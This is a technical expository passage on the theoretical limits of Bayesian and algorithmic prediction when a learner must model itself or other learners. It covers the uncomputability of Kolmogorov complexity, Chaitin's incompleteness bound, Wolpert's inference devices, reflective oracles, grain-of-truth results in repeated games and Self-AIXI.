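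*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* concludes that we can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them. This is compatible with Putnam's argument, despite appearing to contradict it, because the paper's standard is outcome indistinguishability, which requires that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot tell the actual outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. Suppose the learner alternates between forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5, and the threshold device responds with 1, 0, 1, 0. The learner passes a test that rounds forecasts to the nearest per cent, because events with a rounded forecast of 50% happened half of the time. It would fail a test that used the third decimal place, and recording the outcomes still takes slightly more than one bit each.

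### Where the contradiction comes from

It is tempting to conclude that a learner cannot be among its own hypotheses, but a class of hypotheses can easily contain its own mixture. Take the earlier even mixture of a fair coin F and a two-headed coin T, and call it E, so that E = ½F + ½T. If we give F, T and E weights of ¼, ¼ and ½, the mixture of all three is

¼F + ¼T + ½(½F + ½T) = ½F + ½T = E.

A learner that uses these weights therefore has a hypothesis that describes its own forecasts exactly, and nothing goes wrong.

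Sterkenburg points out that the universal mixture also belongs to its own class, because a program can approximate it from below. But each of its forecasts is a ratio of two of its probabilities, and he shows that no program can approximate these forecasts from below. His proof uses another opposing device, which emits 1s until the forecast for a further 1 exceeds ½, then emits a single 0 and starts again. If a program could approximate the forecasts from below, it would eventually detect each time they passed ½, so it could generate the device's output. The forecasts would then have to converge on this computable sequence, but they can't, because the device emits a 0 each time the forecast for a 1 exceeds ½.

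The coins also show what happens when we add the response to a mixture to the class. Let 1 stand for heads. E's first forecast for heads is ¾, so the threshold device emits tails. This rules out the two-headed coin, so E's forecast falls to ½ and stays there, and the device emits tails forever. We could add "always tails" to the class so that the learner can predict this. With F, T and "always tails" weighted equally, the first forecast is ½ and the device emits tails. The forecast then falls to 1/6, so the device emits heads, which refutes "always tails". Only the fair coin is left, so the device emits tails from then on. This response to the new mixture is not in the new class either.

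Dominance implies that no class can contain a hypothesis that correctly predicts how the device will respond to the class's own mixture. Suppose a mixture M gives such a hypothesis a weight of 1/1,024. By dominance, M must then give the device's output a probability of at least 1/1,024, no matter how long the output is. But each symbol at least halves that probability, so after 11 symbols it is at most 1/2,048, which is a contradiction. A smaller weight leads to the same contradiction, though it may take more symbols.

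Hypotheses that refer to the mixture's own forecast can be consistent when the response is gradual. Suppose the learner gives a weight of ½ to a fair coin and ½ to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.9 − 0.6M, where M is now the learner's forecast for the next toss. That forecast has to satisfy

M = ½ × ½ + ½ × (0.9 − 0.6M),

so M = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.538. If we replace the second hypothesis with the threshold device, there is no solution. A forecast below ½ would make the right-hand side ¾, and any other forecast would make it ¼. The same happens for every weight above zero. (Reflective oracles restore a solution by letting the device's answer be random at the threshold.)

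The contradiction therefore arises only if the response to the forecast jumps in such a way that no forecast matches the response it produces. The class of all computable hypotheses contains such a response to each computable predictor, so no computable mixture can cover the whole class.

### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) applies similar reasoning to any physical device that predicts, observes or remembers. Wolpert describes a device by its set-up, which includes the question, the program and any starting data, and its conclusion, which is a yes or a no. Both are facts about the history of the universe, because the device is part of the universe.

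A device "infers" a quantity if it can reliably answer questions of the form "Does the quantity have this value?" For each possible value, some set-up of the device must guarantee the right answer in every history of the universe in which the device has that set-up. Wolpert proves that no device can infer every yes-or-no quantity.

His example is a computer that has to make a prediction today about the state of the universe tomorrow. The laws of physics determine a set of states for tomorrow, made up of everything that can follow from a state today in which the computer's display shows "yes". The computer is asked whether tomorrow's state will lie outside that set. If different states today always lead to different states tomorrow, as in classical mechanics, the right answer is "yes" exactly when the display shows "no", so the computer will be wrong even if its program contains the correct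 answer.

The proof doesn't depend on speed, memory or the order of events, so it also applies to cameras and recording devices, and to computers more powerful than any Turing machine. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to claim that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the future without error. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the theorems hold even though the devices can't refer to themselves. The threshold device doesn't require the learner to have a self-model either.

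Wolpert also proved that if two devices can be set up independently, at most one of them can infer the other. If each could infer the other, we could set up the first so that its conclusion was always the opposite of the second's, and the second so that its conclusion always matched the first's. In a history with both set-ups, the two conclusions would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

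Wolpert suggests that his results can be seen as an uncertainty principle that doesn't come from quantum mechanics. The quantum principle, however, limits what anyone can know about an electron's position and momentum, which are defined without reference to a particular instrument. The question Wolpert's computer can't answer correctly is defined by what its own display shows. He also proves that for every quantity there is some device that infers it, so his theorems don't identify anything in nature that no device could infer. Since the proofs use no particular physical laws, they would hold in any universe, and we can't use them to determine whether a given computer will fail to predict the weather.

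Wolpert accepts much of this. He says the limits often don't matter, because we usually want a device to infer some particular set of quantities rather than all of them. He also rejects the older, stronger claim that a prediction can never account for the effect of someone learning it, citing adaptive control theory. The theorem about two devices is harder to dismiss as a trick question, because it is ordinary to want to know what another forecaster will announce. But the theorem requires every set-up of one device to be compatible with every set-up of the other, and Wolpert notes that two devices can infer each other when this condition fails.

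## What no program can compute about models and their lengths

A device can oppose a learner's forecasts only if it can read or calculate them, so a learner that keeps its forecasts private may never encounter such a device, but it still has to find a good model. An MDL learner that considers every program looks for the shortest one that prints its data. The length of that program is K, and no program can calculate K for every string. The proof of this also limits what a learner can establish about its own models, including its model of itself.

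### Searching for a complicated string

Suppose some program could calculate K. We could use it inside a second program, which goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose K is above a number n. Say this search program takes 1,000 bits and n is 2,000. Writing 2,000 in binary takes 11 bits, so the complete program is 1,011 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate K.

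The search would always find a string, because there are 2²⁰⁰¹ strings of 2,001 bits and fewer than 2²⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 2,000 bits. The program also has to mark where the number n ends. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a code that writes a 1 for each binary digit of the number, then a 0, then the digits, which takes 23 bits here instead of 11. The extra bits don't affect the argument, since n grows much faster than the number of bits needed to write it. If the search program took a million bits, we could use n = 2,000,000.

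Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, presents the proof as a formal version of the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words" defines that number in twelve English words. We can blame the English paradox on the vague word "defined", but in the proof a definition is a program for a fixed machine. That isn't vague, so we have to give up the assumption that a program can calculate K.

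The obvious way to find K(x) would be to run every program up to about the length of x and pick the shortest one that prints x. This fails because some programs never halt, and no program can always tell which ones. (Any candidate for a halting test gives the wrong answer about some program that consults the test and does the opposite.)

A program can store a table of K for finitely many strings, but *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) proves that no program can be right about K on an infinite set of strings, even if it may decline to answer for all the others. Shen also shows that if a program gives only correct lower bounds on K, those bounds never exceed some fixed number.

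The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how to improve this bound by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This record never rises, and it eventually equals K(x). However, the method is extremely slow, and in general we can't tell whether the current value is already a good bound (*Algorithmic information theory*, 2008). The record for a million-bit string might stay at 400,000 bits for a century and then fall to 3,000. If a program could calculate how long to wait, we could compute K(x) by waiting that long and reading the record, so no program can calculate the waiting time either.

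### Chaitin's limit on proofs

The learner might instead try to prove that no shorter program exists. Gregory Chaitin showed in the early 1970s that this works only up to a certain length. His argument applies to any formal theory whose theorems a program can list, and we assume for now that all the theorems are true.

Take a program that lists a theory's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) > n", and then prints x. Suppose the program is 5,000 bits long, including the axioms but not n. Writing n = 6,000 and marking where it ends takes another 27 bits. If the theory proved "K(x) > 6,000" for some string x, this 5,027-bit program would print a string that no program of 6,000 bits or fewer can print. The theory therefore can't prove "K(x) > 6,000" for any string x, although the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

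Shen estimates that for the usual theories of arithmetic and sets, the limit is at most about 100,000 bits. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and write down the results. The chance that some program of up to 100,000 bits prints this string is less than 1 in 2⁸⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹. So we can be practically certain that the string's K is above 100,000, but these theories can't prove it.

According to *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), the theory only has to be consistent and contain some basic arithmetic. A program can then calculate a limit for the theory from its axioms but can't use that limit to find a string whose K is above it.

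Stronger axioms raise the limit, but they have to contain the extra information. For example, we could add a true statement of the form "K(x) > 6,000" as an axiom. The new axiom includes the string x, so the axioms now take more than about 6,000 bits to describe. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states the general rule that a true theory can't prove that a string is more complex than the theory itself, up to a constant. In *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program has the same output, and he finds that proving an N-bit program elegant takes N bits of axioms.

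An MDL learner can therefore confirm that it has found a shorter model by running the model and checking the output, but it can't in general confirm that it has found the shortest one. For the same reason, it can't confirm that what its model treats as noise contains no further pattern.

This also applies to the learner's model of itself. Suppose the learner's code is ten million bits long, and a million of those bits are axioms and rules of proof. It can't prove that any program much longer than a million bits is elegant. It might find a shorter program that prints the learner's code, but it could never prove that there isn't one, unless the code could be compressed to about a million bits. This limit doesn't make the self-model less accurate.

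Differences between complexities are even harder to estimate. An agent's interactivity, for example, is the difference between two values of K. Suppose the best programs found so far take 500 and 300 bits. The true values could be 310 and 300, or 500 and 100, so the difference could be 10 bits or 400.

### Grades of computability

K is upper semicomputable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that never rise and that converge to the right value. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce guesses that never fall and that converge to the right value. A quantity that is both is computable, because a program can produce guesses from both sides and stop when they are close enough together.

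A quantity is limit computable if a program's estimates converge to it, though they may move in either direction before they do. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares such a program to an anytime algorithm. We can stop it at any time and take its current answer, which will be close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is. Leike and Hutter argue that a theoretical ideal should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it.

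The universal mixture M passes this test. A program can run all other programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to its guess for M(x) each time one of them finishes printing x, so M(x) is lower semicomputable. The forecast that the next symbol is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The guesses for both parts can only rise, but the guess for the ratio can move either way:

| Guess for M(x1) | Guess for M(x) | Forecast |
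|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.67 |
| 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.80 |

The forecasts are therefore limit computable, though not lower semicomputable, as Sterkenburg showed with his opposing device.

The forecasts for 0 and 1 can also add up to less than one, because some programs print x and then nothing more. Solomonoff rescaled the two forecasts to add up to one, and the result is still limit computable. Another remedy is to leave out every program whose output eventually stops, but no finite run can confirm that a program will print forever. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines, the resulting mixture isn't even limit computable.

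Choosing actions adds another difficulty. Leike and Hutter had already found that AIXI is limit computable if it may choose any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Without that margin, if two actions are equally good, the estimates of their values may keep changing order, so that the choice of action never settles.

### A ladder of oracles

An oracle is an imaginary source of answers that a program can consult in a single step. A halting oracle correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. Nobody knows how to build one, but it is useful for comparing the difficulty of problems. A program with a halting oracle can compute K(x) by using the oracle to find which programs up to about the length of x halt, running only those, and taking the length of the shortest one that prints x. The universal mixture's forecasts also become computable.

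A halting oracle is not enough to let a learner include itself among its hypotheses, because if the world may contain such an oracle, there are also more hypotheses to consider. Let Ω be the chance that a universal machine halts when its program is chosen by coin tosses. An ordinary program can approximate Ω from below by adding up the weights of the programs that have halted so far. A program with a halting oracle can calculate every binary digit of Ω, because whether this total ever exceeds one half, for example, depends on whether a particular program halts. Ordinary predictors, and even the universal mixture, need about one bit to encode each digit of Ω.

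The learner now needs a mixture over everything that programs with a halting oracle can approximate from below. Kusum explains that the forecasts of the best predictor for this class are limit computable with the halting oracle but not computable with it. A stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle, makes these forecasts computable. But it also creates a larger class of hypotheses, and the forecasts of the best predictor for that class are not computable with the stronger oracle. The same thing happens with every ordinary oracle.

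Making the class smaller doesn't solve the problem either. Kusum notes that no program can list exactly the computable hypotheses whose probabilities sum to one, which would be the natural smaller class. If one could, a program could calculate their mixture, and the device that opposes the mixture would be on the list. A program can list Solomonoff's larger class because it includes hypotheses that lose probability when a program stops printing. As Sterkenburg pointed out, this class also contains its own mixture.

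In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) defined seven classes of hypotheses and asked, for each of the 49 pairs, whether one class has a member that dominates every member of the other. The later paper *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* finds that Solomonoff's class is the largest of the seven that a limit computable predictor (one that an ordinary program could approximate) can dominate.

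AIXI has the same problem with its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version that predicts its actions and observations together, as parts of one history. Choosing the actions is a harder computation than any of the hypotheses can describe, so the process that generates the history isn't among them. They found it hard to prove anything useful about how well such an agent learns its own actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. (They think the best way out is a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.)

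### Computable models with uncomputable posteriors

A hierarchical Bayesian model doesn't have to involve K or the universal mixture, and it can be possible to calculate every joint probability in it to any accuracy. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) proved in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that even then, it may be impossible to calculate what the data imply about the latent variables.

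Their central example has one latent variable, N, which picks a program from a list of all programs. The first program has probability 4/5, and each later one is a fifth as likely as the one before. The data are the binary digits of a number X between 0 and 1. To generate X, a computer runs program N one step at a time and tosses a fair coin at each step to choose the next digit. If the program halts, the digit for that step is 0 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and later digits come from fair coins again. The computer can therefore easily generate as many digits as we like.

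Suppose two programs on the list, A and B, start with equal probability. We know that A runs forever, but we don't know whether B does. If B never halts, X is equally likely under both, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. If B halts at step 50 and the fiftieth digit is 0, the odds become 4 to 3 in favour of B. If that digit is 1, they become 3 to 2 in favour of A. Anyone who could calculate the odds to within 10% would therefore know whether B halts. The list contains every program, so a method for calculating the posterior would solve the halting problem.

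The difficulty arises only when the learner conditions on all the digits at once. After 30 digits, it can run B for 30 steps and calculate the exact odds given those digits. But the odds might change at any later digit, or never. With a halting oracle, a program could calculate the posterior for almost every X.

In that example, the posterior depends on X. Bauwens, Shen and Takahashi (2016), in *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited*, describe a computable model whose posterior is the same for nearly every X but still uncomputable. Given such an X, the latent variable Y is evenly distributed between α and 1, where α is a number like Ω that a program can approach from below but not calculate. They start with a point spread evenly over a square, with X across and Y up. They then move the probability below α sideways onto vertical lines, one horizontal strip at a time.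 Later strips use more closely spaced lines, so their probability moves a shorter distance. If we know X only to a certain accuracy, the later moves don't affect the joint probabilities, so a program can calculate these probabilities from finitely many strips. But an exact X that isn't on any of the lines rules out every Y below α.

Ackerman and colleagues also use self-reference to show how general inference software can fail. Suppose a program takes a description of any joint distribution and an observed value, and reports only true facts about the posterior, such as that Y is below ½ with probability above 0.3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a description can run this program on its own text while it outputs the details of the distribution bit by bit. If the program reports a fact, the description places a small lump of probability exactly at the observed value, which makes the fact false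 without contradicting any detail already output. Since the program never makes mistakes, it can never report anything about this description. The description therefore never adds the lump, and it specifies an ordinary distribution. Every computable distribution has a description like this, so the software can fail on an ordinary model because of how the model is written down.

### When conditioning is computable

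None of this affects the bags of marbles. The colours of a few marbles are discrete data with a positive probability, so the learner can divide one probability by another. It can also use rejection sampling, which means generating imaginary data from the model, keeping only the cases that match the real data, and looking at their latent variables.

For continuous data, Ackerman and colleagues show that Bayes' rule gives a computable posterior if the density of the data given the latent variables is computable and bounded. This covers measurements with independent noise if the noise has a bounded, computable density. A sufficiently smooth, computable noise distribution has a computable density. In the example with programs A and B, noise that blurs X from about the twentieth digit onwards nearly erases the evidence at the fiftieth digit. The learner can then reach any required accuracy by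 running the programs for a limited number of steps.

Symmetry can also help. When the order of the observations doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of one coin, a method by Freer and Roy turns a program that generates the observations into one that calculates the posterior for the hidden distribution behind them.

Real sensors are noisy and report a limited number of digits, so uncomputable conditioning probably won't stop many practical learners. But adding noise changes the posterior, and no program can work out in general how small the noise must be to keep the posterior within a given distance of the noise-free one.

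Computable inference can also take too long. In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, a learner sees a random string only after a one-way function has scrambled it. Such functions are easy to calculate and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hard to reverse. If the string has 256 bits, the learner could in principle find the posterior by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, but no physical computer could try that many.

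### What restricted classes recover

A learner can avoid uncomputability by considering fewer programs. Shen defines a version of K that counts only programs that print x within a fixed number of steps. This version is computable, and it falls to the true K as we raise the limit. The learner can then prove that a model is the shortest that finishes within the limit by trying all the shorter ones. But the learner misses patterns that take too long to compute. If a 500-bit program needs a trillion steps to print a million-bit string, a learner with a limit of a billion steps may find no pattern in the string.

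Restricting the class gives the learner forecasts it can calculate, but it doesn't generally put the learner inside its own class:

| Hypotheses | Can a program calculate the mixture's forecasts? | Does the class contain the mixture? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine coins | Yes | No, but we can add it |
| Programs with limited length and limited steps per symbol | Yes | Not if the mixture leaves any steps and bits to spare |
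| All computable hypotheses | No | No |
| Solomonoff's class | No, only in the limit | Yes, but its forecasts are uncomputable |
| Solomonoff's class with a halting oracle | No, even with that oracle | Yes, but its forecasts are uncomputable with that oracle |

Soares's million short programs are an example of the second row. A shortcut might let the learner calculate their mixture without running them all, but it couldn't bring the number of steps much below the limit for a single program. If some program in the class could calculate the mixture's forecasts using slightly fewer steps and bits than the limits allow, the device that opposes those forecasts would also be in the class, which dominance rules out.

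A learner can give slow programs less weight instead of excluding them. Suppose a program of length L that takes t steps to print the data gets a weight of 2^(−L)/t. The programs that take more than T steps have a combined weight of at most 1/T, so the learner can ignore them once 1/T is small compared with the total weight it has found. It can therefore compute its forecasts to any accuracy.

The price is that the learner needs up to

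L + log₂ t

bits to encode the data, where the universal mixture needs only about L. If a program takes n² steps to print n symbols, the extra cost for a million symbols is about 40 bits, which is negligible. If the number of steps doubles with each symbol, the extra cost is one bit per symbol, and the learner gains nothing from the pattern.

The learner's own forecasts belong to the group that takes a long time to compute. The opposing device makes the learner use about one bit to encode each symbol, so for this device L + log₂ t must be at least about n. The device does little except calculate the learner's forecasts, so calculating them for n symbols takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps once n is well above L. The learner has hypotheses that describe its own forecasts exactly, but they run so slowly that it gives them almost no weight.

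## Reflective oracles and learners that are among their own hypotheses

A learner that penalises slow programs has hypotheses about its own forecasts but gives them almost no weight. An ordinary oracle doesn't solve the problem, because adding one also adds hypotheses whose best predictor can't be computed with that oracle. A reflective oracle avoids this. It answers questions about machines that may query it, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. A learner with a reflective oracle can consider every computable hypothesis as well as itself, and still calculate its forecasts to any desired accuracy.

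*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the idea to solve a problem in game theory. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time and a copy of each other's code. If each could work out the other's choice, the first would always match it and the second would always differ, which is the contradiction in Wolpert's theorem about two devices. Game theorists avoid this by letting players randomise, but they then have to list the players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a player's opponents to be an ordinary part of the world it models.

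### What the oracle answers

The machines in this theory are Turing machines that can toss coins and query the oracle. Given a history x, which is the string of symbols so far, a machine T outputs 0 or 1 or runs forever. A query names a machine T, a history x and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks roughly whether T outputs 1 after x with probability above p. An oracle is reflective if it follows two rules for every query:

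- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle always answers no.

These are T's probabilities when it runs with the same oracle. In every other case, the oracle may answer yes with any probability. That probability is fixed for each query, and repeated queries get independent answers. The 2015 definition had no histories. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the version given here, in which machines can predict one symbol after another.

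Suppose a machine T always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle has to answer yes at a threshold of 0.2 and no at 0.4, and it may do anything at exactly 0.3. Another machine can find T's probability to within a millionth in twenty queries by halving the interval each time, but it can never establish that the probability is exactly 0.3.

### The liar machine

Let L be a machine that queries the oracle on whether L outputs 1 with probability above ½. It then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. L can include its own code in the query by Kleene's recursion theorem. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a, and the rules then determine what a has to be:

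| Assumed value of a | Probability that L outputs 1 | Value of a that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a is below ½, L outputs 1 more than half of the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. If a is above ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Only a = ½ is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers L's query yes or no with equal probability. Both answers are correct when L outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, because yes means only that this probability is at least ½, and no means only that it is at most ½.

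The probability that the oracle answers yes depends on the machine's threshold. If a similar machine uses a threshold of 0.8 instead of ½, then 1 − a has to be 0.8, so the oracle answers yes with probability 0.2.

A machine might try to detect the randomness by repeating the query. Suppose it asks a thousand times whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if every answer is yes and 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals ½ when a is about 0.9993. The oracle then almost always answers yes, but the machine gets a thousand yeses in a row only about half of the time. For any machine that makes a limited number of queries, the output probability changes smoothly with the oracle's probabilities, so the machine can't produce the jump needed for a contradiction.

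### Why a reflective oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to satisfy the rules for all machines at once, and the machines may query the oracle about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible by starting with a guess for every number involved. For each query they guess the probability of a yes, and for each machine they guess the probability that it outputs 1. They then revise all the guesses together:

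1. The guess for a query becomes 1 if the machine's number is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. The guess for a machine becomes whatever its next step implies. If it halts, the guess is its output. If it tosses a coin, the guess is the average of the guesses for the two states it could enter. If it queries the oracle, the guess is again an average, weighted by the guess for that query.

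If some set of guesses is among its own allowed revisions, it describes a reflective oracle. This is a fixed point, like the correct forecast of a traffic jam. The threshold device had no fixed point because its response jumped from 1 to 0. Here, the first rule fills the gap by allowing every value in between, so the graph of responses is an unbroken line and has to cross the line where the response equals the forecast.

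Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that allow a range of results, as long as each range has no gaps and any limit of allowed revisions is also allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version for infinitely many numbers because there are infinitely many machines.

This proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't construct one. Leike and colleagues found a program that approximates one in the limit. The program lists all possible queries. At stage k, it considers tables of answers to the first k queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs the machines in these queries for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and rejects the table if an answer already breaks a rule. It then extends a surviving table to the next query and backtracks if no extension survives. Each stage has only finitely many tables, and because a reflective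 oracle exists, some sequence of tables can be extended forever, so the program backtracks to any given stage only finitely often. After that, later stages can change an answer only by smaller and smaller amounts, so each answer converges to that of a reflective oracle.

### A class that contains its own predictor

A hypothesis has to give the possible next symbols probabilities that add up to one, but the output probabilities of a machine that sometimes runs forever add up to less than one. Suppose a machine T outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and never halts in the remaining cases. The oracle has to answer yes at thresholds below 0.3 and no at thresholds above 0.5, and the rules don't determine its answer in between.

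Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use a stricter definition, in which the answers must switch from yes to no at a single point. If that point is 0.42, the completed version of T gives 1 a probability of 0.42 and 0 a probability of 0.58. Completion never lowers the probability of either symbol, and a machine can find the switching point by halving the interval. (Under the looser definition of 2016, this search can end at different points, so Leike and colleagues take the average.)

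With a reflective oracle, every machine yields a hypothesis whose probabilities sum to one, so listing all the machines also lists every hypothesis in the class. No program can list exactly the computable hypotheses of this kind without an oracle. The class contains all of those computable hypotheses and some uncomputable ones.

It also contains a predictor that dominates the whole class. The obvious mixture is hard to use directly, because its weights 2^(−K(H)) add up to less than one and a program can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues instead define a machine Q that has its own code. After a history x, it outputs the symbol s with probability

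[w(H₁)·H₁(xs) + w(H₂)·H₂(xs) + …] / Q\*(x),

where Q\* is the completed version of Q. To find Q\*(x), Q queries the oracle about itself on shorter histories and never has to run itself. Since completion only adds probability, Q\*(xs) is at least Q\*(x) times this fraction. Q\*(x) cancels, which leaves

Q\*(xs) ≥ w(H₁)·H₁(xs) + w(H₂)·H₂(xs) + …

This is dominance over the whole class. Q\* is itself the completion of a machine, so it is on the list and has its own weight.

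The threshold device is now a possible hypothesis too. Suppose the learner gives a weight of ½ to a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and ½ to a device that queries the oracle on whether the learner's forecast for heads is above ½. The device emits tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the learner's forecast is

M = ½ × 0.7 + ½ × (1 − a).

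If the forecast M were above ½, then a would be 1 and M would be 0.35. If M were below ½, then a would be 0 and M would be 0.85. Both cases are contradictory, so the only solution is M = ½ with a = 0.7.

If the device generates the data, it is among the hypotheses and Hutter's convergence theorem applies. The learner's forecasts and the device's actual probabilities must then approach each other, which can happen only near ½, so in the long run the device behaves like a fair coin. The learner needs about one bit per symbol, as it did without the oracle, but now a predictor that knew the device's rule and had the same oracle would need just as many.

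The device could also read the forecast from a screen. If the forecast is exactly ½, a learner that calculates it by halving intervals will sometimes display 0.500 and sometimes 0.499, depending on the oracle's random answer. The device reacts differently to the two numbers, so its output is still random.

### Learners that model one another

When learners play a game against each other, each learner's environment includes the others. Their beliefs contain a grain of truth if each learner assigns nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use. It is difficult to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses to mixtures of its own members.

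Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players consider only the class of strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, its best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class.

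The reflective class avoids this because an oracle machine can calculate the best reply. It can estimate the value of each action to any accuracy, but if two actions are equally good, no estimate will ever reveal the tie. Leike and colleagues therefore use a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action A − value of action B + 1)/2,

where the values lie between 0 and 1. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle has to answer yes, so the player chooses A. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomise, and either choice is optimal.

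In a single round of matching pennies, these ties produce the randomness that game theorists had to assume. If the second player were more likely to choose heads, the first would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails. The only consistent solution is for both to choose heads with probability ½. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others.

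Leike and colleagues' grain-of-truth theorem applies to players that have to learn. If a program can approximate a prior over the class from below, the class contains a best strategy for a learner with that prior. A Bayesian learner can therefore have the correct hypothesis among its hypotheses even when its environment contains other Bayesian learners as powerful as itself.

### When good prediction leads to equilibrium

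Having a grain of truth doesn't guarantee that the players reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two players in repeated matching pennies who don't know what game they are playing. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Both can learn to predict what happens, and either could then win every round by changing its choices. But each started with a prior that gives a very high probability to never getting any reward again if it departs from its routine. Since the routine earns some reward, neither player takes the risk or learns that the danger isn't real.

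Players do better when they explore, for example by Thompson sampling. A learner using this method picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues show that if all the players do this with suitable priors, each player's probability of being within a small margin ε of its best reply tends to one. This holds for any computable game, even one the players don't know. But the players may not learn how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes, so their plans for those cases can remain poor.

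Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players with a grain of truth, in a repeated game that they know, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium. The 2016 paper presented this as an immediate consequence of its own theorem, provided that the players also know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues object that the paper neither proved this nor constructed the necessary class of strategies. They supply both the proof and the class, and find that the players don't need to know how the others reason. In their theorem, each player predicts the others with a strategy that dominates the class and then plays a best reply. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time.

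This seems to conflict with earlier proofs that no class of strategies can have all the properties one might want. John Nachbar's version requires, among other things, that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the random strategy makes with at least some minimum probability. The reflective class doesn't meet this requirement. It contains a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to find out what machine number t would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is some machine on the list, so in the round matching its number, it makes a move that the first strategy never makes.

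Dean Foster and Peyton Young's version adds a small random amount to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players stop randomising and fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem allows only countably many strategies and excludes arbitrary real-valued payoffs, and that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value by how it completes machines that don't halt. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much the result depends on the oracle, since the players in matching pennies keep randomising because the oracle keeps their options tied.

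### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI plans by assuming that it will choose the best available action at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its later actions instead. It has one mixture over possible environments and another over strategies it might be following. For each action it could take now, it calculates the expected reward of taking that action and then behaving as the second mixture predicts. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

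Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.4 immediately. Action B gives nothing now but leads to a second choice, between rewards of 1 and 0. AIXI values B at 1, because it assumes it will choose correctly. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 0.3 chance of choosing correctly, it values B at 0.3 and takes A. If it has since chosen well in similar situations and now puts the chance at 0.9, it takes B. Wyeth and colleagues see this as an extreme form of what many learning programs do when they train a model on the results of a computationally intensive search, so that they need less search later.

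The 2023 argument that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI assumed that the agent's own strategy was in the class the agent used to predict itself, but gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class is one. The argument also needs a technical condition about how the agent would act after histories that its own strategy wouldn't produce. They point out that nobody has shown that this condition holds for any pair of classes.

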